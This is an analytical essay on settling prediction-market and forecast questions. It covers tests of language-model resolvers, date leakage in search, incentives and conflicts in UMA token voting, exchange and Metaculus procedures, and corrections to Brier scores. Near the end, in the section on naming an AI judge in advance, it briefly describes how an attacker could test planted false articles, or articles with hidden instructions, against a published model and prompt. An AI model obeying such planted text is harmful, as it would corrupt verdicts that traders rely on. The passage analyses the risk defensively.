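Wen and colleagues tested five models on harder material, 259 disputed Polymarket markets that later reached a final resolution. They gave the models each market's rules and told them to search for information from before UMA's decision. Each model answered three times per market, and its majority answer counted.

| Model | Agreed with the final resolution | Gave the same answer all three times |
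|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.58% | 87.64% |
| Qwen Max | 89.19% | 96.14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.03% | 95.75% |
| GPT-4o | 78.38% | 64.09% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 71.43% | 86.10% |

With 259 markets, an agreement rate near 90% has a margin of error of almost four percentage points, so the test can't rank the first three models. The search version of GPT-4o repeated its own answers more often than the ordinary version but agreed with the final resolution less often, which again shows that stability is a poor sign of accuracy.

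The table shows agreement with UMA's verdicts, which may be wrong. In the market on Zelensky's suit, a model that answered Yes would count as mistaken, although the BBC and other outlets had called the outfit a suit. A model could also raise its score by predicting how the token holders would vote instead of applying the rules, which might help a trader but would not make the model a better judge. Someone would have to review the 27 cases where DeepSeek disagreed with UMA, without knowing either verdict, to find out which side was right.

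The 259 markets probably also include many easy ones. More than 80% of the disputes UMA counts are over proposals made too early, and most of those are simple to resolve once the event is over. If the same share applied here, about 207 of the markets would be easy and 52 would be hard. A model that disagreed with UMA on 27 markets, all of them hard, would match it on only 25 of the 52 hard ones, or 48%. This is a worst case, since models make mistakes on easy questions too, but an overall agreement rate near 90% is consistent with it.

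### Whether the models could have seen the result

Wen and colleagues ran the test after UMA had made its decisions, and they relied only on instructions to stop the models from using later information. A resolver should have access to evidence about the event, but not to a page that reports how the market resolved, because that page gives away the answer.

Even a search engine's date filter doesn't reliably keep out later information. For *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched Google for evidence on 393 resolved Metaculus questions, excluding pages dated after each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page still contained major information from after the question opened, and for 41%, at least one page directly gave the answer. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 81% and 55%.

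The later information got through in several ways. For a question about North Korean missile tests, Google returned a 2017 database that its owners had kept updating and a 2016 article with a newer headline in its list of related stories. Other pages showed the wrong date for their last update. Sometimes a page revealed the answer by leaving something out. For example, a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war.

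Such pages can make a model look much more skilful than it is. On 93 questions, a model's Brier score was 0.242 when it saw only pages without later information and 0.108 when it saw the most revealing ones. The researchers chose these questions because the search had found a page that revealed the answer, so the effect would be smaller on a typical set.

An instruction to ignore later pages is weaker than a filter, so some of Wen and colleagues' models may well have found the result. They can't have copied it every time, since the best ones still gave different answers from about a tenth of the resolutions. A stricter test would block Polymarket's and UMA's pages and news stories about each resolution. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) does something similar for forecasts. It filters search results by date and screens them with a model, limits its data tools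 to earlier dates, and blocks the websites that would reveal the resolution. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that a search engine may also rank old pages using later information, and suggests searching a saved collection of pages from the right period instead.

### Predicting disputes from the rules

In a second experiment, Wen and colleagues tested whether models could predict which markets would end in a dispute. They gave four models twelve worked examples, then only the rules and dates of 549 disputed markets and 549 undisputed ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with 57% accuracy compared with 50% for guessing, but it identified only a third of the disputed markets.

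The results don't fully support the researchers' conclusion that disputes come mainly from events outside the text, such as conflicting news reports. GPT-4o was right on only 40% of 1,098 markets, which is too far below half to be bad luck. Reversing all its answers would have made 60% of them right, so the rules or dates must have contained some useful information that the model misinterpreted.

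*Can AI Fix Bad Rules?*, a 2026 essay from the newsletter Free Systems, reports a stronger result. A model graded about 10,000 sets of market rules on ten possible faults, and a statistical program learned from real disputes how much weight to give each fault. Given a disputed contract and an undisputed one, the program picked out the disputed one about three times in four. The most useful warning signs were a vague main question, uncertainty over which person or organisation counted, and no named source.

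Three in four is not directly comparable with 57%, because choosing between two contracts is easier than classifying each one alone. The difference in how disputes were defined probably matters more. Free Systems left out disputes over early proposals, which have little to do with wording, while Wen and colleagues included them. The essay raises the concern that the grading model may have already known about some of the disputes, and describes a planned test on markets that haven't resolved yet. If the result holds, the text of the rules gives useful but incomplete warning of a dispute, and a question writer could use such a model to find weak wording before publishing.

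### Why a majority of models adds so little

Kota tested whether several models would correct each other's mistakes, using 1,189 questions from Kalshi that had closed since May 2025. For each question, three models received the same set of up to ten documents from a search engine, and each gave a verdict with a confidence between 0 and 1.

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano or GPT-4o | 82.34% |
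| DeepSeek V3 | 82.42% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.24% |
| Majority vote | 82.93% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 83.43% |
| Discussion, then a vote | 76.11% |

The first row lists two models because the thesis is inconsistent. The model is GPT-5 Nano in the description of the method but GPT-4o in the results. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to ask which one Kota used.

The weighted vote beat DeepSeek alone by 12 questions. Kota calls this gain statistically significant, but the significance tests in the thesis compare the voting methods with each other and with discussion, not with the best single model.

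Voting would have helped far more if the models' mistakes had been unrelated. Suppose three judges are each right 82% of the time. The majority is right if all three are right, or if two are right and one is wrong:

0.82³ + 3 × 0.82² × 0.18 = 0.914

So three independent judges would reach about 91%, compared with the 82.9% that Kota observed. The models fell short because they tended to be wrong about the same questions. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, where 0 means their mistakes were unrelated and 1 means they always failed together. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time.

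On 114 questions, all three models were wrong. If their mistakes had been unrelated, this would have happened on only about seven. The majority vote was wrong on 203 questions, so more than half of its errors were unanimous, and no way of counting the votes could have corrected those.

Some of this correlation comes from the design of the test. The models read the same documents, so a missing fact could mislead all of them, as it did with Glen Powell. Agents that search separately might share fewer mistakes. But models can also misread good evidence in the same way. One question asked whether the first budget reconciliation bill to become law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. The documents implied cuts of about $825 billion. The correct verdict was Yes, but all three models answered No, despite identifying the cuts, because no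 document confirmed that the bill had become law.

### Whether discussion made the models worse

In the discussion method, each model first answered alone. It then saw the other two models' verdicts and reasoning, without their names, and could change its answer. This method was about seven percentage points less accurate than a weighted vote. Kota's explanation is that models with confident but wrong arguments persuaded the others to abandon correct answers.

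The thesis's figures contradict this explanation. The models changed their answers only 88 times in 3,567 opportunities, 45 times from right to wrong and 43 times from wrong to right. That is a net loss of two correct answers, while the gap between the two methods is more than 80 questions.

Most of the drop in accuracy must therefore have happened before the discussion. If we undo the changes the models made during discussion, they were right about 75% to 76% of the time in the first round, compared with 81% to 82% when the three were tested alone. Kota describes the two procedures as identical up to that point, so something else must have differed, perhaps the instructions or the processing of the answers. The experiment does show that discussion failed to help, because the changes were about as likely to be wrong as right, but it doesn't show that discussion lowers accuracy by seven percentage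 points.

### Which verdicts need a person

A researcher can accept the most reliable verdicts and have a person check the rest. Kota sorted the questions by whether the three models agreed and whether their average confidence was above or below the median of 0.91. The table shows the majority verdict's accuracy in each group.

| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 97.87% of 563 questions | 75.42% of 415 |
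| Two against one | 56.52% of 46 | 58.18% of 165 |

If the system settles only the questions on which the models are unanimous and confident, it settles 47% of the set and gets 12 wrong. The majority was right on only 69% of the other 626 questions, so those are worth having a person check. Confidence is informative only when the models agree, because when they were split, they did little better than a coin toss however confident they were.

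The 97.87% figure may not hold for other questions. Kota calculated it on the same questions that determined the cutoff of 0.91, and the 1,189 questions came from only 703 markets, so they are not all independent. Anyone adopting the rule can get a more reliable estimate by choosing a cutoff on one set of questions and measuring its accuracy on another.

The rule also can't catch a mistake that all the models make with confidence, so a person should review any No based only on a failure to find reports, unless the agent has checked a complete record. A person should also resolve a random sample of the questions whose verdicts were accepted, because otherwise nobody would notice if the models started to fail on a new kind of question.

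### Why the accuracy figures cannot be ranked

The three tests differ in almost everything that affects accuracy, so their results are not enough to conclude that Bosse and colleagues built the best resolver, Wen and colleagues tested a weaker one and Kota tested the weakest.

| | Bosse and colleagues | Wen and colleagues | Kota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best result | 96 of 100 correct | 89.58% agreement | 83.43% correct |
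| Questions | Written by agents, and kept only if very clear and easy to check | Polymarket markets that somebody had disputed | Kalshi questions on many subjects |
| Evidence | Agents searched the web freely | Models searched the web, with instructions to ignore later pages | Up to ten documents, the same for every model |
| Verdict treated as correct | One expert's | Polymarket's final resolution | Kalshi's resolution |

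The share of questions that resolved No also differs, so a judge who always answered No would have been right about 71% of the time on Bosse and colleagues' questions but only 59% on Kota's.

A question's subject can affect accuracy more than the choice of model. Chainlink, a company that supplies data to blockchain programs, tested GPT-4o on 1,660 Polymarket outcomes, each from a market with more than $100,000 of trading. Chainlink's *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* reports that the model resolved 89.3% of them correctly. It scored 99.7% on sport but 84.3% on politics, so adding more football matches would have raised its average without improving the resolver. It had trouble counting events over a period, such as one person's posts about a cryptocurrency in March, and working out which of two announcements came first. Accuracy improved when the system rewrote questions to include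 explicit dates. Kota adds that large markets get more press coverage than small ones, which makes them easier to research.

Leaving out difficult cases can also change the result. UMA's *AI Is Helping Us Find the Truth. Here's How* (2025) reports that its system is about 95% accurate when early and ambiguous cases are excluded, and about 78% accurate when they are included. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, cites 75% for the same system overall and 99.3% on sport and asset prices. It compares these figures with 98.2% for answers that people propose to UMA. But people can choose which questions to answer and wait until the result is clear, so this isn't a direct comparison either.

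To compare resolvers, a researcher needs to run them on the same questions and check their verdicts against the same reference. The questions they disagree on are the most informative, and a person can review those without knowing which system gave which answer. Researchers need to repeat the comparison whenever a developer releases a stronger model. Most of the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and the best ones of December 2026 would probably make fewer mistakes in searching and reading. They would still need a rule for deciding when an unsuccessful search justifies a No.

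### Choosing the resolver in advance

In an essay for a16z crypto, Hall proposes that a market name the language model that will resolve it before trading begins. The market's creator would record the exact version of the model, its instructions and the sources it may use, and nobody could change them later. Traders could inspect all of this before deciding whether to take part. A model has no money on the outcome and nobody can bribe it, although someone could still plant a false story in a source it reads.

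Hall argues that such a judge needs to be predictable rather than perfect, because traders who know how a model tends to rule can allow for it in the price. This is reasonable for a market but less convincing for measuring forecasting skill, because a forecaster who knows that the judge answers No whenever it finds no reports can score well by predicting its mistakes. The market price would then be a forecast of the judge's verdict instead of the event.

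Fixing the model also means using an old one. A prediction made in 2026 about 2030 would be judged by a model four years out of date, if its developer still offered it. For long-range predictions, it is better to fix the criteria, the sources and a procedure for choosing the model, such as taking the one that makes the fewest errors on a set of questions with known answers. The choice would then depend on evidence from the time of the judgment, and nobody could pick a model because they liked its verdict.

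## Settling cases on which judges disagree

People can dispute a verdict even when the judge was chosen in advance, so somebody has to make the final decision. Polymarket, Kalshi and Metaculus each give that decision to a different body.

### A vote of token holders

According to Polymarket's documentation and UMA's *FAQs*, a disputed market on Polymarket's main exchange goes through these steps:

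1. Somebody proposes an outcome and posts a bond, typically $750. The documentation still describes this as open to anyone, although Polymarket began restricting it to users with a good record in August 2025.
2. For two hours, anyone can challenge the proposal by posting a bond of the same size. If nobody does, the market resolves.
3. A first challenge only leads to a new proposal. If somebody challenges that one too, the question goes to a vote.
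4. Both sides have 24 to 48 hours to present evidence on Discord, a chat service.
5. People who have staked UMA tokens, which means locking them up, then have 24 hours to vote in secret. They can choose No, Yes, Unknown or Too Early. Each voter submits a scrambled version of the answer, which nobody else can read, and may replace it until time runs out.
6. Over the next 24 hours, the voters reveal their answers. An answer that its voter doesn't reveal doesn't count.

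Each staked token carries one vote. According to UMA's *DVM 2.0*, a description of the voting system, voters must cast at least 5 million votes, and 65% of all staked tokens must back the same answer. A vote that falls short moves to the next round, and after four failures voters can delete the question. A challenger receives half of the proposer's bond if they are right and loses their own bond if they are wrong.

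Polymarket's newer US platform doesn't use UMA. Its staff decide outcomes directly, so the company runs two different procedures under one name.

### A decision by the exchange

Kalshi names the sources for each contract, such as a sports league for a match or a statistics agency for unemployment, in terms it files with the CFTC. According to Shepstone's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*, Kalshi's markets team then checks the source and decides the outcome. Traders can press a "Request to Settle" button, but this is only a suggestion. Ambiguous cases can go to the Outcome Review Committee, a committee of the company's board whose decisions are binding. Kalshi's rulebook (2024) provides for this committee in the same section as a disciplinary panel and an appeals committee, but Shepstone found no independent appeal for a trader who thinks an outcome is wrong.

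If Kalshi considers an outcome impossible to resolve, Rule 6.3(c) lets it pay everyone at the last traded price, as it did after the Super Bowl. Its terms for one group of sports contracts provide for "the last fair price", which the exchange sets at its discretion, if a whole season is cancelled. In March 2026, after a backlash over a contract connected with Iran, Kalshi wrote a rule for contracts about a person who dies. These contracts now settle at the last price before the death, and the committee can set a fair value if necessary, according to DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash*.

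A price from before the surprise is a reasonable estimate of what each contract was worth. A later price is harder to justify because, once traders have watched an ambiguous event, it mostly reflects how they expect Kalshi to rule. Kalshi would then be dividing the money according to guesses about its own decision.

A refund returns what each trader paid, so it is the closest an exchange comes to annulling a bet. It is fair only if the outcome is in doubt. In January 2026, Kalshi refunded traders who had bet that the San Francisco 49ers would win more than 10.5 games, although the team had won 12. It paid them in full only after the mistake had drawn wide attention online. Shepstone's list of similar errors suggests that publicity often gets such mistakes corrected, as an appeal would.

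### A decision by platform staff

On Metaculus, an administrator resolves each question by reasonably interpreting its written criteria, and annuls it or calls it ambiguous if no answer fits. A forecaster who objects can tag the administrators in a comment. Metaculus requires stronger evidence for a complaint if nobody raised the problem while the question was open, which discourages forecasters from looking for ambiguities only after they have lost. Administrators can change a resolution that was wrong on the information available at the time.

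Objections go back to the Metaculus staff who made the decision, and the competition rules let Metaculus settle every question "at its sole discretion". For questions it expects to be among the most important 1%, the site can instead appoint a Resolution Council, a person or group named in the criteria before the outcome is known. Ordinary question writers can't appoint themselves or their friends to a council.

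### Paying voters to match the majority

UMA has no independent record of the right answers, so it treats the majority's answer as correct. Voters who chose another answer or didn't vote lose 0.1% of their stake. Voters in the majority share the lost tokens in proportion to their stakes. UMA says that voters "are incentivized to vote with the majority".

Suppose the dispute about the publisher's translators goes to such a vote, and Ruth has staked 10,000 tokens. She thinks the rules support Yes, but that No has a 90% chance of winning. Assume whichever answer wins gets three-quarters of the staked tokens, and that Ruth's stake is too small to affect the result. She loses 0.1% of her stake, or 10 tokens, if she votes with the minority, and gains 10 × 25/75, or 3.33 tokens, if she votes with the majority.

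| Ruth's vote | If No wins (90%) | If Yes wins (10%) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | +3.33 | −10 | +2.00 |
| Yes | −10 | +3.33 | −8.67 |

Voting No, the answer she believes is wrong, earns her 10.67 tokens more on average. If p is the chance that No wins, voting No earns an average of 13.33 × (2p − 1) tokens more than voting Yes, so No is the better vote whenever p is above one half. Her own reading of the rules affects her earnings only if it helps her guess how other people will vote.

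UMA traded at about 51 cents in May 2026, which makes the advantage worth only about $5.40. A voter could easily afford to give that up in order to vote honestly, or to protect a bet on the market.

### Why voters might still converge on the truth

UMA's defence relies on an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling. If two people must meet in New York but can't arrange a place, they do best to choose one that each expects the other to think of. Hochgürtel and the Oxford law professor Horst Eidenmueller suggest Times Square at noon in their essay *Guessing Is Not Judging*. Schelling called such an answer a focal point. If voters can't see each other's votes and expect everyone else to read the rules honestly, an honest reading is the focal point. Ruth would vote Yes if she thought most voters would interpret the rules as she does.

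This works if the answer is plain. When somebody proposes the winner of a match that hasn't finished, any voter can predict that the others will choose Too Early. Many disputes are over such premature proposals, according to UMA. Hochgürtel and Eidenmueller are therefore too pessimistic about UMA's cases when they argue that a dispute is usually a sign that no obvious answer exists, since otherwise the parties would have settled.

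Their other, stronger objection is that voters can converge on a shared mistake or prejudice as easily as on the truth, and earn the same rewards. In hard cases, voters may also converge on whatever they expect a powerful participant to want. Polymarket Guide's *Accusations from the "Yes" Side* records complaints that people follow the largest token holders for this reason.

One example is a $12 million Polymarket market on whether Donald Trump would talk to Xi Jinping in March 2026. Trump had told reporters that the two had spoken, but Chinese state media hadn't confirmed it. Devor (2026) reports in a Barron's investigation, *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*, that the price of Yes rose as high as 96.5 cents after a voter with roughly 10% of the voting power announced a Yes vote on Discord. Polymarket then declared that there was no "consensus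 of credible reporting" that the two had talked. Dozens of voters switched, and the market resolved No.

The voters may have found Polymarket's argument convincing. But a voter who cared only about the reward would have voted the same way, because the company's statement showed how the others were likely to vote. Secret voting couldn't prevent this, since voters can still announce their choices and the company can still publish its view.

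### Voters who have bet on the outcome

Two newspaper investigations in May 2026 used public blockchain records to find out whether UMA's voters also bet on the markets they judge. Devor randomly sampled 50 disputes from a four-month period. In 36 of them, at least one voter had an active bet on the market, and in every case the voter voted for the side that would pay them.

The Wall Street Journal reports that nothing prevents holders from voting on their own bets (Osipovich and Kessler, 2026, *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes*). The Journal linked at least 60% of active voters directly to Polymarket accounts and found a voter with a direct stake in roughly one in five disputes, according to Chepkova (2026, *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*).

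The two estimates, 72% and about 20%, are too far apart to be due to chance, since the margin of error for a sample of 50 gives the first a range of about 58% to 83%. The newspapers may have covered different periods or used different standards for linking a voter to a bet. Both could also have missed people who bet and vote from wallets with no visible connection.

Voting in line with a bet doesn't prove dishonesty, because someone who sincerely believes the rules point to No has good reason both to buy No and to vote for it. Comparing voters who have bets with voters who don't on the same disputes would give better evidence, as would checking whether people change their votes after changing their bets.

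Hart Lambur, UMA's founder, told Barron's that the votes in question didn't change any result. This is a fair reply to the charge that those voters stole particular markets, but it is little evidence of what a large holder could do. The Journal found that the ten largest wallets had more than half of the voting power in most disputes, and Outlook Money's *How Nine Crypto Wallets Influence Billion-Dollar Polymarket Disputes* describes a similar concentration among nine wallets. Since a verdict needs 65% of the staked tokens, a group with slightly more than 35% can block one.

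Polymarket replied that the penalties create "strong financial disincentives" against voting for a false outcome, whatever the voter has bet, but the size of the penalty doesn't support this. In the dispute over Ukraine's minerals, one holder voted with 5 million tokens, about a quarter of the vote, in a market with more than $7 million of trading. At the May 2026 token price, a wrong vote with that many tokens would cost about $2,550.

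UMA's better argument is that it locks staked tokens for a week and expects their price to fall sharply if voters corrupt a result. The same 5 million tokens were worth about $2.55 million, so even a 10% fall would cost their owner a hundred times the penalty. But this deters only verdicts that buyers of the token would recognise as corrupt. If the rules have two plausible readings, a holder can vote for the profitable one without giving anyone proof of bad faith.

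UMA also overstates what an attack would cost. According to its FAQs, an attacker would need 65% of all UMA tokens, but the rule in *DVM 2.0* refers only to staked tokens. Shepstone compares the market value of 51% of the tokens, about $22 million, with some $330 million held on Polymarket. The 51% threshold isn't right either, and buying that many tokens would raise their price, but the comparison shows that the money at risk has outgrown the value of the tokens meant to protect it.

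Polymarket also pointed out that only 0.21% of its markets had gone to a vote in the past year. That limits the damage to the platform as a whole, but it doesn't help traders in a disputed market. In *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (July 2026), Vigna reported a lawsuit alleging that the process is open to manipulation.

Some voters defend voting on markets they have bet on. A prominent member of UMA.rocks, a group that pools its members' votes, admitted to doing so, and the group removed him over allegations of market manipulation. He told the Journal that the choice was between "traders with a conflict of interest, or morons with no conflict of interest". People with money at stake often do know the rules best, but they can present their evidence without voting.

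Paying independent judges would not be very expensive. UMA held 354 votes on Polymarket's markets in March 2026. If three judges each spent an hour on every case, that month's work would take 1,062 hours, which is full-time work for about seven people. The larger obstacle may be legal. Chepkova writes that using outside voters helped Polymarket argue that its offshore exchange was decentralised and beyond the CFTC's jurisdiction.

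Kalshi avoids votes by anonymous bettors, but it has its own conflict of interest. The attorney general of Massachusetts complains that the company both writes the rules and decides how they apply, with no independent party involved. Kalshi told Barron's that it tries to prevent disputes by writing contracts that cover every possible scenario, but this doesn't always work, as the Super Bowl contract shows.

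### Letter or purpose

Every judging body has to decide what to do when a rule's wording and its evident purpose lead to different answers. Metaculus follows the wording wherever it can, because all the forecasters could see it. UMA's voters give more weight to purpose. According to Polymarket Guide, they ask how a reasonable participant would have understood the market when it opened. In a market on whether somebody ate a sandwich, for example, a hot dog doesn't count, even if some definition of "sandwich" would include it.

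A question's purpose can outweigh a technical reading of its wording. One market asked whether Elon Musk would leave DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting body. A trader could have argued that Musk had never formally joined and so couldn't leave. But an earlier market had resolved that he had joined, and voters treated the second question as a follow-up to the first.

But each side in a serious dispute has its own account of the purpose. A judge who may appeal to purpose freely can therefore justify almost any verdict, and forecasters then have to predict the judge's sympathies. Following the text strictly has drawbacks too. A commenter on *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* observes that Metaculus questions quite often resolve against the answer most people would give, because of something nearly everybody considers a technicality.

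A research team usually does best with the compromise suggested for the missile contract, which uses a question's purpose only to choose between readings that the wording allows. The team should state the purpose in one sentence when it writes the question, so that nobody has to reconstruct it later. If clear wording produces an absurd verdict, the team can report the verdict and flag it, or annul the question under a rule it has already published.

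### Clarifications, precedents and reasons

A judging body may notice an ambiguity while forecasting is still open. Polymarket can add "Additional context" to a market as long as this doesn't change the question's fundamental intent, and it expects UMA's voters to take the addition into account. The voters seem to defer to these additions, since Shepstone cites an analysis which found that UMA had never overturned one. Metaculus is more cautious because a clarification can hurt people who forecast under the other reading. It prefers to clarify a question only if it opened recently or if the added detail leaves the meaning mostly unchanged, and it annuls many of the other ambiguous questions.

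When a clarification is made matters more than whether it is called one. If judges clarify a question before anybody knows the outcome, forecasters can update their forecasts, and the team can score the earlier ones separately. Once the outcome is known, a clarification that settles the question is a verdict, and judges should follow the same procedure as for any other verdict. They should hear both sides and should not claim that the rule always had this meaning.

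Following past rulings can make verdicts more predictable, but it can also repeat a bad ruling's mistake in later cases. During a dispute over a motor race in 2025, Polymarket suggested that UMA avoid precedents, but two days later it hoped that the community could agree on fair ones, according to Polymarket Guide's *Polymarket's Response*. It then released markets for the next race with clearer rules. The clearer rules were the most useful response, because a trader can find a rule on the market's page more easily than an old vote.

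Outsiders often accuse UMA's voters of ignoring their own precedents. Polymarket Guide gives the example of two markets whose rules both allowed judges to rely on a consensus of credible reporting. In one, about a race in Detroit, voters insisted on official confirmation. The other, about the Democratic nomination for mayor of New York, resolved on press reports, but nobody challenged the proposed result, so the voters never ruled on it. The example shows that traders can't count on similar rules to produce similar results, but not that the voters contradicted themselves.

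Such comparisons are much easier when judges give reasons. A UMA vote produces an answer and a vote count, but nobody has to explain the result. Voters do argue on Discord, so Hochgürtel and Eidenmueller go too far if they mean that the system leaves no room for deliberation. Kalshi makes its decisions internally.

Reasons can even change what the majority verdict should be. Suppose three judges apply the regulators test from earlier, under which a decision must be binding and must concern how a developer builds or offers AI:

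| | Is the decision binding? | Does it concern AI? | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | No | Yes | No |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

When a claim has several conditions, most judges may agree that each one is met while most also call the claim false, because different judges reject different conditions. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. Nobody will notice it if the judges submit only their verdicts. A team should decide beforehand whether to go by the majority on each condition or the majority on the whole claim. Voting on each condition is usually better, because the published reasons will then support the verdict.

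### Naming an AI judge before the forecasts

In a16z crypto, Hall proposes having a language model judge the outcome, with the model and its prompt chosen and locked in before trading begins. This would remove the two main weaknesses of UMA's vote, because the model has no bets and nobody pays it to guess what other judges will say. Hall points out that such conflicts of interest are older than cryptocurrency. In the market for credit default swaps, which pay out if a company or country fails to repay its debts, committees of large market participants vote on whether a default has occurred. Critics have accused these committees of secrecy, conflicts of interest and inconsistent decisions.

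Hall would store the details on a blockchain so that nobody could add a rule during trading, as Polymarket did in its market on Strategy's bitcoin sale.

Someone could still manipulate the model by planting news stories, so Hall recommends relying on several independent sources. He also considers whether someone could corrupt the model's training data, which would be costly and would require acting long before the contract existed.

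Publishing the prompt creates a risk that he discusses less. An attacker who has the same model can test hundreds of false articles in private and publish only the one that changes the verdict. The article could also contain hidden instructions to the model. Nobody can privately test articles on a human panel in this way. The person who writes the market can similarly try different wordings, find one that the model interprets unexpectedly, and bet accordingly. Other traders can run the same tests, but few will do so for a small market.

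A fixed judge also can't correct a plain mistake. Traders may be able to price in a model's general habits, but not a single misread date. Hall suggests letting people decide how to handle obviously wrong answers, but if they can overrule the model whenever they like, they replace it as the judge. Most of the benefit would remain if people named in advance could overrule the model only for listed errors, such as using the wrong date, misquoting a source or ignoring one of the criteria, and had to publish the correction.

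The proposal's publisher, a16z crypto, invests in cryptocurrency businesses, and Fortune's *Polymarket* page reports that the firm put $2.5 million into Kairos, which is building a tool for prediction-market traders. Hall, a Stanford professor, works with the firm's research lab and advises technology companies and blockchain projects. These interests are a reason to ask whether the blockchain is necessary, though they don't make the argument wrong. A research team can get much the same assurance by publishing a dated file with the model's version, prompt and permitted sources before it collects any forecasts.

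### A procedure for a research team

A team checking a few hundred predictions needs judges who gain nothing from the verdict and a way to reach a decision when they disagree, but it doesn't need tokens or bonds.

1. Before collecting forecasts, the team publishes the criteria, the purpose of each question, and the names of two judges and an arbiter. None of the three may have built the model or made any of the forecasts. In the bet about cultured meat that Gil describes, the arbiter had to be found near the deadline, when each side could already guess which candidates would favour it.

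2. The two judges resolve every claim alone, without seeing the forecasts. They record their evidence, say whether each condition is met, and choose Yes, No or "cannot be decided". One of them can be a language model with a fixed prompt. The team pays human judges for each case and never for agreeing.

3. If the verdicts differ, the judges exchange their reasons and have a week to look for missing evidence. A judge who changes a verdict must name the fact or the clause that prompted the change. This makes it harder to give in just to end the argument.

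4. If they still disagree, the arbiter receives both sets of reasons without names and decides each condition separately. If the wording and the purpose leave two equally good readings, the arbiter annuls the claim. The arbiter also checks a random sample of the claims on which the judges agreed, because they may have made the same mistake.

5. The team publishes the verdicts and reasons, and accepts objections for two weeks. An objection has to offer new evidence or identify a specific error, and somebody who hasn't judged the case reviews it. If a mistake comes to light later, the team corrects the verdict and publishes the old and new scores together.

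6. The team keeps a log of disputed claims and uses it to improve the wording of its next questions. Judges follow earlier rulings on the same wording unless they explain why a ruling was wrong.

A language model can do more of the work if the team has tested it, since Kota's three models were right about 98% of the time when they were unanimous and confident. Without that help, two judges who each spend 13 minutes on each of 200 claims need about 87 hours between them. If they disagree on 15%, the arbiter has 30 cases to settle, which takes about 15 hours at half an hour each. Loosely worded claims will take longer. A team that doesn't have the time should have both judges assess a random sample of the claims, because a single judge working through the whole list can't show which verdicts are in doubt.

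## Scoring a forecaster when some verdicts are uncertain

Even a careful procedure produces some wrong verdicts and leaves some claims undecided, and both affect a forecaster's score. A researcher who knows how often judges get the verdict wrong can adjust the average score to account for those errors. This correction doesn't work for ambiguous claims, which have no right verdict, so the researcher has to decide how to count them.

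### What wrong verdicts do to a Brier score

Suppose a judge gives the wrong yes/no verdict with probability e, whatever the claim and the forecast. Let d be the distance between the forecast and the true outcome, so that a 95% forecast of an event that happened has d = 0.05. The forecast scores d² if the verdict is right and (1 − d)² if it is wrong. Its expected score is:

(1 − e)d² + e(1 − d)² = d² + e(1 − 2d)

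The errors therefore add e(1 − 2d) on average. The table shows the effect when 5% of verdicts are wrong:

| Forecast for an event that happened | Score with the right verdict | Expected score with 5% wrong verdicts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | +0.045 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.11 | +0.02 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.61 | −0.03 |

Lower scores are better, so the errors make good forecasts look worse and bad ones look better. The effect is largest for confident, correct forecasters, because a wrong verdict moves their forecast from almost the best possible score to almost the worst. The expected score of the 95% forecast becomes 19 times as large, while the 70% forecast's score rises by less than a quarter.

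A forecaster who knows the judge's error rate, e, can score better by hedging. If the forecaster thinks an event has probability p, the chance that the judge will record Yes is e + (1 − 2e)p, and forecasting that number gives the best expected score. With e = 0.05, someone who believes 95% should forecast 90.5%. Over many such events, the hedger would average 0.086 and an honest forecaster 0.088. With perfect verdicts, the honest forecaster would score better, averaging 0.0475 against the hedger's 0.0495.

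### Correcting for a known error rate

If the researcher knows the error rate, and it is the same for both kinds of mistake, there is a simple correction. The researcher replaces the recorded verdict y, which is 1 for Yes and 0 for No, with:

ŷ = (y − e) / (1 − 2e)

With e = 0.05, a recorded Yes becomes 1.056 and a recorded No becomes −0.056. When an event happened, the judge records Yes 95% of the time, so the average of ŷ is 0.95 × 1.056 − 0.05 × 0.056, or 1. When it didn't happen, the average is 0. The values lie slightly outside the range from 0 to 1 to make up for the occasional wrong verdict.

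The corrected verdict has to go into the expanded form of the Brier score. When y is 0 or 1, (p − y)² equals p² − 2py + y, so the researcher calculates:

corrected score = p² − 2pŷ + ŷ

This expression doesn't square ŷ, so the score is right on average if ŷ is. A 95% forecast of an event that happened gets −0.0475 after a recorded Yes and 0.9525 after a recorded No. Weighted by how often each occurs, these average 0.0025, the true score. Putting ŷ into the original squared error would add e(1 − e)/(1 − 2e)² to the average, about 0.059 here. Forecasters who answered the same questions would keep their expected ranking, but their scores would all be worse on average than their true scores.

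*Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) gives a version for unequal error rates. If the judge records Yes for a share e₀ of the events that didn't happen, and No for a share e₁ of those that did, the corrected verdict is (y − e₀)/(1 − e₀ − e₁), where y is 1 for a recorded Yes and 0 for a recorded No. The paper proves that the expected score then equals the score against the true outcomes, so forecasters have no reason to hedge.

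The correction is reliable only for averages over many claims, and a bad judge makes it much noisier. With e = 0.4, wrong verdicts cause ten times as much random variation as with e = 0.05, so the researcher would need about a hundred times as many claims to reduce it to the same level.

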